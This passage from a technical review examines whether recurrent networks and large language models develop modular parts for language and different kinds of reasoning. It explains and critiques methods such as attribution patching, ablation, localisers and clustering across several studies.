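Wang's group had already found a simple form of reuse. They switched on the rule inputs for Anti and Delayed Go together and set the Go input to −1. The network then performed the Delayed Anti task well, although it had never received this combination of inputs in training. The same arithmetic failed for a matching task. The two accounts are thus more similar than their different terms make them seem. Driscoll and colleagues mainly add a mechanism and explain why groups of neurons are visible in some networks and not in others.

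Both studies found much more reuse than Csordás and colleagues did. One likely reason is that the cognitive tasks all use the same outputs and mostly the same stimulus inputs, so the network doesn't have to move information to a shared part and back. Csordás and colleagues suspected that spare capacity discourages sharing, but when Driscoll and colleagues tested networks almost ten times larger, without noise, the tasks still shared motifs.

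### The number of tasks, network size and growth

Neither study of recurrent networks measured how modular the wiring was as a whole. Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, did this for networks trained on the same 20 tasks or on fewer of them. They divided the neurons into groups and calculated

Q = (1/m) × sum of [A_ij − (k_i^in × k_j^out)/m]

The sum covers all pairs of neurons i and j in the same group. A_ij is the absolute weight of the connection between them, k_i^in is the total weight entering i, k_j^out is the total weight leaving j, and m is the total weight in the network. This is the Q that Lange and colleagues used, adapted to directed connections.

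The number of tasks had no apparent effect on modularity (Q) in networks with 64 or 32 recurrent neurons. With 25 or 16, networks trained on more tasks were more modular, and those trained on only three were clearly the least modular. Wu and Gu suggest that modules help a network reuse scarce neurons. But the smallest networks also performed worse, so the extra modularity may be a feature of networks that can't learn all their tasks rather than a good way to handle many. The paper reports neither ablations nor a shuffle baseline.

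Wang's group found functional clusters in networks of 128 to 512 neurons, well above the sizes at which the number of tasks affected Q. Functional specialisation therefore does not require a shortage of neurons, even if a shortage does affect the wiring.

Wu and Gu also compared networks that grow with networks whose 800 connections are fixed from the start. The growing networks began with 84 neurons and no connections, then gained ten connections every 500 training batches until they also had 800, about a ninth of all possible connections. They were more modular than the fixed networks whether new connections favoured nearby neurons, ignored distance or followed a mixture of the two rules. Performance also depended more on modularity in the growing networks than in the fixed ones.

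A later preprint by Wu and colleagues, *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture*, compares networks trained on one task, on several tasks at once, and on several tasks introduced one after another. Networks trained on several tasks were more modular than those trained on one, especially when the tasks exceeded the networks' capacity. Introducing the tasks one after another produced the most modular networks, which also kept their performance better when the researchers removed selected connections. The wiring was closer to that of brains than the wiring of networks shaped only by spatial constraints, both in how densely a neuron's neighbours connect to each other and in how long the connections are.

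Wang's group, however, found that two decision tasks that had used mostly separate groups of neurons shared most of their neurons when networks learned tasks in sequence, with a method that protects the weights important to earlier tasks. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex of a monkey doing similar tasks showed the same kind of overlap. This doesn't strictly conflict with the finding by Wu and colleagues, because they measured connections, while Wang's group measured which neurons take part in which task. A group of strongly connected neurons can serve several tasks at once.

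## Do language models use different neurons for language and for different kinds of reasoning?

Wang's group and Driscoll and colleagues trained their recurrent networks on lists of separate tasks. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, but text is so varied that a good prediction can depend on grammar, arithmetic or a guess about what someone feels. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports that large models use largely different neurons for language and for three kinds of reasoning, and that this division resembles the one in the human brain. The evidence is good for the few neurons that most influence each answer, but the division is much weaker among neurons with less influence.

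### Four domains and 46 tasks

Han and colleagues sorted 46 tasks into four domains, each linked to a network of brain regions. The Multiple Demand network is active during many difficult tasks, including mathematics and reading computer code. The Theory of Mind network is active when people think about what others believe or feel. Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are two versions of a problem with one difference that changes the right answer.

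| Domain | Tasks | Brain network | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | Language | "the actresses" (stand) becomes "the actress" (stands) |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | Multiple Demand | 132 − 129 becomes 130 − 129 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | Intuitive Physics | a rubber duck dropped in water becomes an iron chain |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Theory of Mind | someone who won a competition has now lost it |

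The formal tasks consist of nine on arithmetic, four on logic, and seven on code and simple algorithms. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested many of the 46 tasks in a brain scanner. They assigned those tasks to a brain network based on general knowledge of that network from neuroscience. If a model groups the tasks in the same way, its grouping matches these expectations, which may be wrong for some tasks.

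The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. None has mixture-of-experts layers, so their designs don't divide the feed-forward neurons of a layer into groups. They date from 2024 and early 2025, and the results may not hold for stronger models released since. For each model, the researchers used only pairs for which it got both versions right, and left out a task if fewer than 60% of the pairs met this standard.

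### Ranking neurons with attribution patching

To find out whether a neuron matters, one can record its activity on one version of a problem, insert that activity while the model processes the other version, and see how the answer changes. The models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million feed-forward neurons, so testing each one separately would take too long. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, from one run on each version and one calculation of gradients. A gradient is the rate at which a result changes when a number inside the network changes slightly. The score of neuron i is

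(zᵢ on the original − zᵢ on the alternative) × gradient of L with respect to zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the neuron's activity, and L is the logit of the right answer for the original minus the logit of the right answer for the alternative. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

For example, the original might be "The keys on the table", which requires "are", and the alternative "The key on the table", which requires "is". Suppose three neurons have the following values.

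| Neuron | Activity for "keys" | Activity for "key" | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Giving neuron A its "keys" activity should raise the preference for "are" by about 0.6. Neuron B responds to the plural but has no effect on the verb. Neuron C affects the verb but is equally active in both versions, so it can't explain why the answers differ. These are estimates because the method assumes that L changes linearly with a neuron's activity.

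Han and colleagues calculated the scores at the last token before the answer and summed them over all the pairs in a task. They selected the neurons with the highest positive scores, up to 0.1% of all neurons, or 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

### Overlap and damage

For each pair of tasks, the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one, as Andrade and Konkle did for circuits. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

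They then tested the neurons by ablation. While a model worked on one task, they replaced the activity of another task's top neurons with the activity those neurons would have had on the alternative version of the current problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks were from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they weren't.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss within the domain | Loss in other domains | Loss from other domains' neurons |
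|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The last three columns give losses in percentage points. Language shows the clearest double dissociation. Replacing the activity of language neurons hardly affects reasoning, and vice versa. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Its neurons matter more for social tasks than for others, but neither comparison was statistically significant in the ablations.

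The overall averages mostly reflect formal reasoning, which supplies 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs because it has so many tasks. If all four domains counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be about 19 points instead of 25.9, and the average overlap would be about 11%. The difference between same-domain and cross-domain pairs would still be large.

Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by their overlaps, without using the domain labels. They compared these groups with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree only by chance. The index was 0.78, which is high. But they had set the number of groups to four, so the result doesn't show that four is the natural number of groups.

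Tasks that shared many neurons in one of the six models usually did so in the other five, much as the same brain region can be found in different people. However, all four domains have most of their top neurons in the same middle and late layers, and only language has a substantial number in the early layers.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

An overlap of 3.0% between domains looks close to nothing, but it is far above chance. If two random sets each contain a share p of all neurons, on average a share p² is in both, and a share 2p − p² is in at least one. The expected overlap is therefore

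p²/(2p − p²) = p/(2 − p)

For p = 0.1%, two random sets of neurons would overlap by 0.05%. The sets for tasks from different domains overlap about 60 times as much, and those for tasks from the same domain about 260 times as much. The true chance level is probably somewhat higher, because the top neurons are concentrated in certain layers. But even if all of them came from the same tenth of the network, random sets would overlap by only 0.5%.

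In Mistral-Small-24B, the overlap was 11.1% within domains and 3.2% between them. This means that two tasks from the same domain share about 260 of their 1,311 top neurons, while two tasks from different domains share about 80. Two random sets of the same size would share one or two. So even within a domain, about four-fifths of one task's top neurons aren't top neurons for another.

This makes it harder to say that each domain has a single module. The 260 shared neurons could be roughly the same ones for every pair of tasks. Or tasks A and B could share one set of neurons and tasks B and C another, while A and C share very few. Both arrangements can produce the same average overlap, but only the first has a group of neurons that every task in the domain uses.

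The contrast also depends on the number of neurons counted. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with larger and smaller sets, and the last column adds the overlap expected from the formula above.

| Neurons counted per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
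| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

At 0.05%, the overlap within domains is more than five times the overlap between them, but at 5% it is only 1.4 times as high. Han and colleagues point out that large sets drawn from a limited pool must overlap more, but this explains only a small part of the change, since random sets of that size would overlap by 2.6%, compared with the observed 10.2%. Most of the extra overlap comes from neurons that modestly influence tasks in several domains. The domains are therefore separated mainly in each task's most influential neurons, and the network as a whole is much more mixed.

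Ablations in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, had a similar result. Ablating the top 0.1% of neurons for a domain lowered scores by 18 points in that domain and 2 points in the others, as unweighted averages across the four domains. Ablating the top 5% lowered scores by 43 points in that domain and 17 in the others.

### What the ablations remove

The main ablations replace the chosen neurons' activity with their activity on a similar problem. If the problem is 132 − 129, for example, the neurons receive the activity they would have for 130 − 129, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues prefer this method to setting neurons to zero, which can put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. The resulting damage may then have little to do with the neurons' function.

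But an intervention can hurt a model's performance by misleading it, without removing anything it needs. In Qwen2.5-32B, setting the top neurons to zero or to their average activity caused much smaller losses within each domain.

| Domain | Misleading activity | Average activity | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
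| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Disabling the same neurons with either of the gentler methods lowers scores in other domains by less than one point, so the damage is still selective. However, the model can still do most of its physical and social reasoning without the neurons that ranked highest for it. A brain lesion that lowered a patient's score by two to four points would be weak evidence that the damaged region was necessary. Han and colleagues disabled only a thousandth of the neurons at a time, and others may be able to do the same work.

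In one example with a larger lesion, they asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car for several days would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the model explained the physics correctly but made grammatical mistakes. When they instead set the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons to zero, it wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong. This is a double dissociation, but on only one question.

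The method also misses neurons like C in the example above, which affect the answer but are equally active in both versions of a problem. A neuron that detects subtraction could be essential to solving the problem and still score zero. The same is true of neurons that process the question's wording, if it is the same in both versions. Han and colleagues also measured scores only at the last token, so the scores leave out what a neuron contributes at earlier tokens.

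These "language neurons" are thus mainly neurons that help choose between forms such as "is" and "are". Reasoning can continue without them because it doesn't depend on that choice. The result doesn't show that a model without the neurons it uses to read could solve a problem stated in words.

### Reasoning or shared wording?

Tasks within a domain also resemble each other in ways that have little to do with reasoning. Physical problems mention objects and materials, and social problems mention people and feelings. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same layout, with two solved examples before the question, and three social tasks also begin this way. Neurons that respond to a topic or a layout could therefore produce some of the overlap.

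To test this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts instead of their neurons, using four measures that ranged from shared words to the meaning of whole sentences. Grouping by neurons had matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. The best prompt measure, which compared sentence meanings using a model called SBERT, reached only 0.39, and counting shared words reached 0.12.

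They also tested whether belonging to the same domain predicted neuron overlap after controlling for prompt similarity. It did with all four similarity measures, but its coefficient was only 0.14 with SBERT, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the others. Similar meaning therefore probably explains a good part of the overlap within domains, though not all of it.

This control compares prompts but not answers. Most arithmetic problems and many of the code problems have numerical answers, and attribution patching measures effects on the answers' logits. A neuron that raises the logit of a particular number could therefore score highly on all these tasks without doing any calculation. Social problems with numerical answers would help separate the two explanations. If the kind of reasoning determines which neurons a task uses, these problems should still share neurons mainly with other social tasks.

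Han and colleagues present GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters, as further evidence that the data alone don't create the pattern. It got both versions right for 77% of the language pairs, but for only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social pairs. Guessing would give 25%, and GPT-2 did worse than that on the reasoning pairs because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions. The overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap between them, but only 1.6 times without the language tasks. Han and colleagues conclude that the division among kinds of reasoning appears only in models that can reason.

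The comparison shows that the method doesn't produce four clear domains from every model, but it is a weak test of the explanation based on wording. The scores depend on how a model reacts to the difference between two versions, and GPT-2 barely reacted to it in the reasoning tasks, so its rankings there may be mostly noise, whatever its neurons represent. GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size, age and training. A better comparison would use copies of one large model saved at different points in its training, because it would show whether the domains separate as the model learns to solve the tasks.

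### Localisers from brain scanning

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) chose neurons with a localiser, a short test that neuroscientists use to find a region in each person's brain. To find the language network, neuroscientists have people read sentences and lists of pronounceable non-words, and mark the places that respond more to the sentences.

AlKhamissi and colleagues gave ten language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each 12 items long. They measured units in the running sum after each transformer block, rather than the feed-forward neurons that Han and colleagues studied. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 such units. They then selected the units whose average response to sentences most clearly exceeded their average response to non-words, using a t-test to account for variation in the responses.

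These units behaved much like the brain's language network. They responded most to sentences and least to scrambled non-words, with lists of real words and sentences with invented content words in between. They also responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences. Setting 0.125% of all units to zero clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks, whereas zeroing random units had little effect. With 1% of its units set to zero, Mistral-7B could no longer complete the phrase "The quick brown fox" and mostly repeated the word "fool".

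The results for reasoning were mixed. To find a Multiple Demand network, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard arithmetic problems with easy ones. They expected removing the selected units to do more damage on harder mathematics questions, and it did in three of ten models. For Theory of Mind, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs or maps. In four of ten models, the selected units mattered more than random ones for questions about what a character believes.

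Several differences could explain why Han and colleagues found a more consistent division. Their models were larger (AlKhamissi and colleagues used none above 13 billion parameters), and they used many tasks per domain instead of one benchmark. The selection method probably matters too. A localiser finds units that respond differently in two conditions, whether or not the response affects the answer. In the earlier example, it would select neuron B, which detects the plural but doesn't influence the verb. The Theory of Mind localiser also used only ten stories per condition, which is enough for a brain scan but may be too few to pick reliably from more than 100,000 units. Applying both methods to the same models and tasks would show how much each difference matters.

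The two studies seem to disagree about language, but they can both be right because their methods select different units. Han and colleagues found that replacing the activity of language neurons lowered scores on reasoning tasks by less than half a point. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that a model without its language units can't understand the input, so it can't do any task presented in words. They found their units by comparing sentences with non-words, which picks out units a model may need whenever it reads a sentence, while Han and colleagues compared pairs like "keys" and "key", which picks out neurons that matter for one grammatical choice. In the brain, the language network can fail while arithmetic survives, partly because people can receive an arithmetic problem without sentences, whereas a language model receives every problem as text.

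*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) offers a less favourable explanation of the language units. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even storing these values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. If the localiser selected these outliers, setting them to zero would damage the model whether or not they had anything to do with language. Comparing them with random units would not rule this out, because a random sample would contain few outliers.

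A t-test partly prevents units from being selected just because their activity is large, since a unit with large but erratic activity doesn't get a high score. A fairer control would remove units with equally large activity that don't prefer sentences.

### Does grammar have one set of units?

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) used a localiser to look within the language domain. For each of 67 phenomena of English grammar, they compared 1,000 grammatical sentences with ungrammatical versions. In seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, they selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most between the two.

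They also checked for the outlier problem. When they split the pairs for a phenomenon in half and ran the localiser on each half, the two sets of units overlapped by 63% to 95%. When they used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", the overlap was about 1%, as expected by chance. If the method were just selecting units with unusually large or variable activity, the false labels should have produced high overlap too. This is good evidence that their units respond to grammar, but it doesn't settle whether outliers affected the comparison of sentences with non-words.

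Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for random units. The drop ranged from less than one point in a DeepSeek model to 21 points in a Gemma model. In some models, then, the units respond consistently to a phenomenon, but zeroing them barely lowers accuracy.

No unit was among the top 1% for all 67 phenomena in any model. The clearest shared group was for agreement, the rule that certain words must match in number or gender, as in "these dishes" or "the keys are". Different tests of agreement between a determiner such as "this" and its noun shared 69% of their units on average, compared with 40% for agreement between subject and verb and 23% for agreement between a pronoun such as "herself" and the person it refers to. These phenomena shared only 8 to 10% of their units with phenomena from other categories. Tests of quantifiers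 such as "every" shared 2% with each other.

Agreement showed the same pattern in Russian and Chinese. Among 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units for subject–verb agreement. This suggests that agreement is a real category for these models, but that grammar as a whole has no single set of units.

These results also affect how to interpret Han and colleagues' language domain. Five of its eight tasks test agreement, and a sixth asks for the singular or plural of an invented word. At least 10 of the 28 pairs used to calculate the overlap within language therefore compare one agreement task with another. A broader sample of grammar might have produced a lower overlap and a less distinct language domain.

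### From the most important neurons to whole circuits

Hanna and colleagues examined a broader division, between formal and functional competence, which comes from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). Formal competence is the ability to get the form of language right, including grammar, word forms and word meanings. Functional competence is the ability to use language for other purposes, such as reasoning or stating facts, so it includes the arithmetic and logic that Han and colleagues call formal reasoning. The 2023 paper argues that a language model will need to be modular, with separate parts for the two kinds of competence, to use language successfully in real life.

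Hanna and colleagues looked for this separation in five models with two to eight billion parameters, using five formal and five functional tasks. They looked for everything a model needs for a task, whereas Han and colleagues took a fixed number of top neurons. They studied the connections between a model's components, mainly its attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its feed-forward networks. They ranked these connections using a method related to attribution patching but more accurate. Then they kept just enough of the top connections for the model to retain 85% of its performance when the remaining connections carried information from the altered version of the problem. The resulting circuits contained between 0.7% and 3% of a model's connections on average.

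Formal tasks overlapped only slightly more with each other (a median of 15%) than with functional tasks (11%), and the median overlap between two functional tasks was also 11%. Nearly all of these overlaps were well above chance. Grouping the tasks by overlap didn't separate formal tasks from functional ones. Three functional tasks that require keeping track of people or objects in a short text overlapped more, with an average overlap of 27%.

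Every circuit included all of the model's feed-forward networks, which Hanna and colleagues describe as a backbone. Because each network counts as a single component, two tasks could use entirely different neurons within it and both circuits would still include it. Han and colleagues could detect such a division because they looked at single neurons.

The number of parts counted may explain even more of the difference. When Han and colleagues counted the top 5% of neurons for each task, the overlap within domains was 1.4 times the overlap between them. Hanna and colleagues found a ratio of about 1.4 for formal tasks too (15% to 11%). The studies used different tasks, models and components, so the close match is partly luck. But a circuit that retains 85% of performance has to include many parts of modest importance, and in Han and colleagues' results, domains share those parts most.

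A second test gives more weight to the important parts. Hanna and colleagues ran each task with the circuit they had found for another task, and measured how much of the intact model's performance it recovered:

(performance with the circuit − performance with everything altered) / (performance of the intact model − performance with everything altered)

A formal task's circuit recovered a median of 11% on other formal tasks, and a functional task's circuit recovered 14% on other functional tasks. When circuits were tested on tasks of the other type, the medians were only 1% and 5%. When the researchers grouped the tasks by these results, all five formal tasks fell into the same group. The separation was even clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single units instead of connections.

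In the journal version, Hanna and colleagues conclude that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, though not every formal task needs all of them. This agrees with Han and colleagues' conclusion that language differs from reasoning mainly in the most influential parts of the model. But a circuit that recovers 11% of the performance on a related task lacks most of what that task requires, so the shared mechanisms are only a small part of what a model uses for language.

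## What groups appear when the functions are not named in advance?

Han and colleagues sorted their tasks into four domains before they looked at any neurons, and Hanna and colleagues sorted theirs into two types. Such studies can test a division researchers already have in mind but may miss one nobody has thought of. Other researchers have therefore grouped the parts of a language model first and then asked what each group does. Some of the groups they found are more specialised than random ones. But the method often determines the number and size of the groups, and neurons may not be the right units to group.

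### Sorting neurons and texts together

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for groups of neurons and groups of texts at the same time. They ran 7,000 text samples through Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and recorded the activity of the feed-forward neurons in a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each sample. Each cell contains the average size of the neuron's activity over the sample's tokens, rescaled so that every row has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A positive number means that the neuron was more active on that sample than its average across all samples.

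In this study, a module is a set of neurons paired with a set of samples that activate them strongly. The researchers choose the number of modules, K, and the method looks for the division with the highest value of

L = ξ × B

Here ξ is the average of all cells whose neuron and sample belong to the same module. B is a balance score. A module with |U| neurons and |S| samples covers |U| × |S| cells, and

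B = K / [1/(|U₁| × |S₁|) + … + 1/(|U_K| × |S_K|)]

Without B, the best division might have one huge module and many tiny ones. Two modules have a balance score of 50 if they cover 50 cells each, but only about 2 if one covers 99 cells and the other covers 1.

The algorithm improves a division step by step.

1. Start with a rough division from a standard method such as k-means.
2. Keep the samples where they are. Take each neuron in turn and move it to the module that gives the highest L.
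3. Keep the neurons where they are and do the same for each sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing moves.

To check whether the modules were informative, Yu and colleagues described each sample by K numbers, the average activity of each module's neurons. A simple classifier used these numbers to predict which of seven categories, such as coding, translation or ethics, a new sample came from. Guessing would be right 14% of the time. The table gives the results for the largest model.

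| Modules requested | ξ | Accuracy | Best accuracy with five other clustering methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 60% | 53% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 75% | 73% |
| 15 | 0.87 | 82% | 79% |
| 20 | 1.01 | 82% | 80% |

The modules contain a lot of information about the kind of text, but with ten or more modules, quite different groupings contain almost as much. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that these are the right groups.

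The researchers named the modules by giving a language model the samples that activated each one most. In an example with five modules, the model's labels were prompts that assign a role or task, short direct queries, text in languages other than English, creative writing, and competitive programming problems. Most of these are kinds of prompt rather than kinds of reasoning. The table records activity on every token, whether or not it affects the answer, so it would include a neuron like the earlier one that detects a plural but has no effect on the verb.

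### What the method decides beforehand

The method always returns the number of modules requested and puts each neuron in exactly one of them. Yu and colleagues call this a simplification and suggest looking afterwards for other modules that a neuron takes part in. The modules are therefore "decoupled", as the title puts it, partly because the method requires them to be. L can't be used to find the best number of modules either, because the highest possible balance score shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

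The balance score also makes the modules nearly equal in size. The largest model has about 530,000 feed-forward neurons, and with 7,000 samples the highest possible value of B is 530,000 × 7,000/K². The reported values are 96 to 98% of that maximum. The choice of texts also makes a clean division more likely, because the researchers took equal numbers of samples from the seven categories and left out any that fitted more than one.

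Yu and colleagues compared their modules only with those from other clustering methods. They report no results for random groups of neurons, shuffled tables or untrained models, and no ablations. However, pure noise can't explain their scores, because if every cell were an independent random number, moving each neuron to the best of ten modules would raise ξ to only about 0.06, compared with the reported 0.70.

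The more serious possibility is that the activity varies smoothly, with no groups in it. Imagine neurons and texts spread evenly around a clock face. Each neuron responds most to texts at its own hour, and its response falls off gradually towards the opposite hour. Nothing changes abruptly anywhere on the clock, yet the best division into five modules would give each one a fifth of it. If the response follows a cosine curve, the score is

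ξ = √2 × (sin(π/5)/(π/5))² ≈ 1.24

This value is higher than any in the study, and the balance is perfect. Showing that the modules have real boundaries would require finding a gap between them, or a number of modules that fits the data clearly better than any other.

### Groups that beat random ones

*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) had already compared such groups with random ones in older, smaller models. The study used T5, an ordinary transformer, and Switch Transformer, a similar model with mixture-of-experts layers. The researchers divided each of T5's feed-forward layers into groups with an existing method based on correlations between the layer's neurons. Both models had 16 groups per layer.

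They then tested how well each neuron's activity predicted the answers to 576 yes-or-no questions of three kinds: which of two senses a word has, whether a stated fact is true, and how to label a text in standard language tasks. For each question, they marked the 1% of neurons in a layer that best predicted the answer. They called a group functional if it contained more marked neurons for one kind of question than chance would explain (p < 0.001). The table gives the share of groups that met this standard.

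| Groups | Word senses | Facts | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, groups based on correlations | 34% | 21% | 12% |
| T5, random groups | 25% | 6% | 1% |
| Switch Transformer, built-in experts | 35% | 26% | 22% |
| Switch Transformer, random groups | 23% | 5% | 0.3% |

Random groups often pass the test for word senses because the same neurons perform well on many of these questions. For facts and tasks, the correlated groups in T5 clearly outperform random ones. This supports the view that related neurons group together even without branches. Groups specialised in tasks were almost twice as common among the built-in experts, but the models differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of branches.

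Zhang and colleagues also divided T5's layers more finely and added noise to the groups that best predicted the answers on four sets of language tasks. Adding noise to 10% of the groups in the last four layers, or about 3% of all groups, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to near chance. This lowered accuracy more than adding noise to the same share of individually chosen neurons. Accuracy also fell on five other sets of tasks that weren't used to choose the groups, so the groups are important for language tasks in general. The experiment doesn't show a double dissociation, because it didn't identify a second function that survived the damage.

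During training, the ranking of groups by how well they predicted the answers was largely stable after about 15% of the steps, while the ranking of individual neurons took about 75%. An average over many neurons is steadier than a single neuron, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because random groups took longer to settle than correlated ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a transformer forms its coarse divisions first and the functions of single neurons later. A follow-up paper, *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Huang and Fu, 2023), fine-tuned ordinary language models as mixtures of experts built from such groups, without adding any parameters, which shows that groups found after training can serve as branches.

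### Skills and whole weight matrices

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) found much weaker localisation. They use "module" to mean a whole weight matrix, the table of weights for one step of a layer's computation. Their three models are all from the Llama 2 family and have seven of these matrices in each layer.

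The researchers began with 53 skills, such as working memory and empathy, and 174 sets of multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 listed the skills that each question required. For each set, the researchers then pruned the model and recorded how much of each matrix survived. They combined these results to link skills to matrices. Finally, they used an algorithm that determines the number of groups automatically. It grouped the skills that relied on similar matrices, and the matrices that served similar skills.

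The groups of skills matched the usual cognitive categories (memory, executive function, language and social cognition) no better than chance. The adjusted Rand index was between −0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.78 for Han and colleagues' tasks. The groups of matrices had different mixtures of skills. But when Bhandari and colleagues fine-tuned only the matrices linked to a set of skills, the model became no more accurate on questions that matched those skills than when they fine-tuned an equal number of randomly chosen matrices. Fine-tuning all the matrices worked best. Bhandari and colleagues call this weak localisation and compare it to the brains of birds and small mammals, where specialised parts depend heavily on one another.

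This is evidence against skills having their own layers or matrices, but it is weak evidence about smaller groups. A feed-forward matrix connects to every hidden neuron in its layer, so two skills could use entirely different neurons in the same matrix. The random matrices in the fine-tuning test were also of the same type as the chosen ones and came from only one or two layers away, so they may have had similar functions. The skill labels are also a weakness, because skills and matrices are linked only through the question sets. Two skills that GPT-3.5 assigned to the same questions will seem to use the same matrices, regardless of how the model handles them.

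### Features that share neurons

Grouping neurons makes sense only if each neuron belongs mainly to one function. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, is a reason to doubt this. Each feature then has its own direction instead of its own neuron. Two neurons can store three features like this:

| Feature | Activity of neuron 1 | Activity of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
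| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for feature A, a later neuron multiplies the two activities by the numbers in A's row and adds the results. The total is 1 if only A is present, and −0.5 if only B or only C is present. A neuron that outputs zero for negative totals therefore gives the right answer. The same method works for B and C. If A and B are present together, they interfere, and the total for each falls from 1 to 0.5. The arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together.

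Neuron 1 takes part in all three features, so dividing the neurons into groups can't separate the features. Superposition might even hinder the formation of large functional parts. Features that rarely occur together, such as one for computer code and one for love poetry, interfere least when they share neurons. A network short of neurons might therefore use the same neurons for distant domains, which could explain some of the overlap between domains that Han and colleagues found among less influential neurons.

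### How a rotation can erase the modules

Modules can also disappear from the weights without any change in what a network computes. Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂, hidden units h₁ and h₂, and outputs y₁ and y₂. The units are linear, so each one outputs its total input unchanged. The network copies each input to its own output:

h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂
y₁ = h₁, y₂ = h₂

It has two perfect modules with no weight between them, and switching off h₁ ruins only y₁. Now rotate the hidden activity by 45 degrees and adjust the output weights to compensate:

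h₁ = 0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂, h₂ = 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂
y₁ = 0.71h₁ + 0.71h₂, y₂ = −0.71h₁ + 0.71h₂

The number 0.71 stands for 1/√2. Substituting the first line into the second gives y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂, as before. But all eight weights now have the same size, and if we put one input, one hidden unit and one output in each group, half of the total weight is on connections between the groups. Switching off h₁ disrupts both functions, leaving both outputs at (x₁ + x₂)/2. The two functions are still separate, but they now depend on combinations of the hidden units, as in the sums and differences that Saha and colleagues describe.

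A nonlinear function applied to each unit removes most of this freedom. Suppose the hidden units output zero whenever their total is negative, and the inputs are x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The original network still outputs 0 and 1. In the rotated network, h₁ has a total of −0.71 and outputs zero, while h₂ outputs 0.71, so both of the network's outputs are 0.5 instead of 0 and 1. One can still renumber or rescale such units without changing the function, but rotating them generally changes it.

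A nonlinearity acts on each feed-forward neuron separately, so grouping these neurons isn't arbitrary, although training may still spread a function over many of them. But no nonlinearity acts on individual units of the running sum between a transformer's blocks, so one can rotate the sum almost freely if the surrounding weights compensate. AlKhamissi and colleagues found their language units there. The very large activations of some of these units suggest that training still favours certain axes, although the network's function doesn't require it.

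### Lobes of learned features

One response to superposition is to group features instead of neurons. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which features were active in each 256-token block. For each pair of features, they calculated a coefficient that is 1 if the two are always active in the same blocks and about 0 if they coincide only by chance. They then used spectral clustering to divide the features into groups, which they call lobes.

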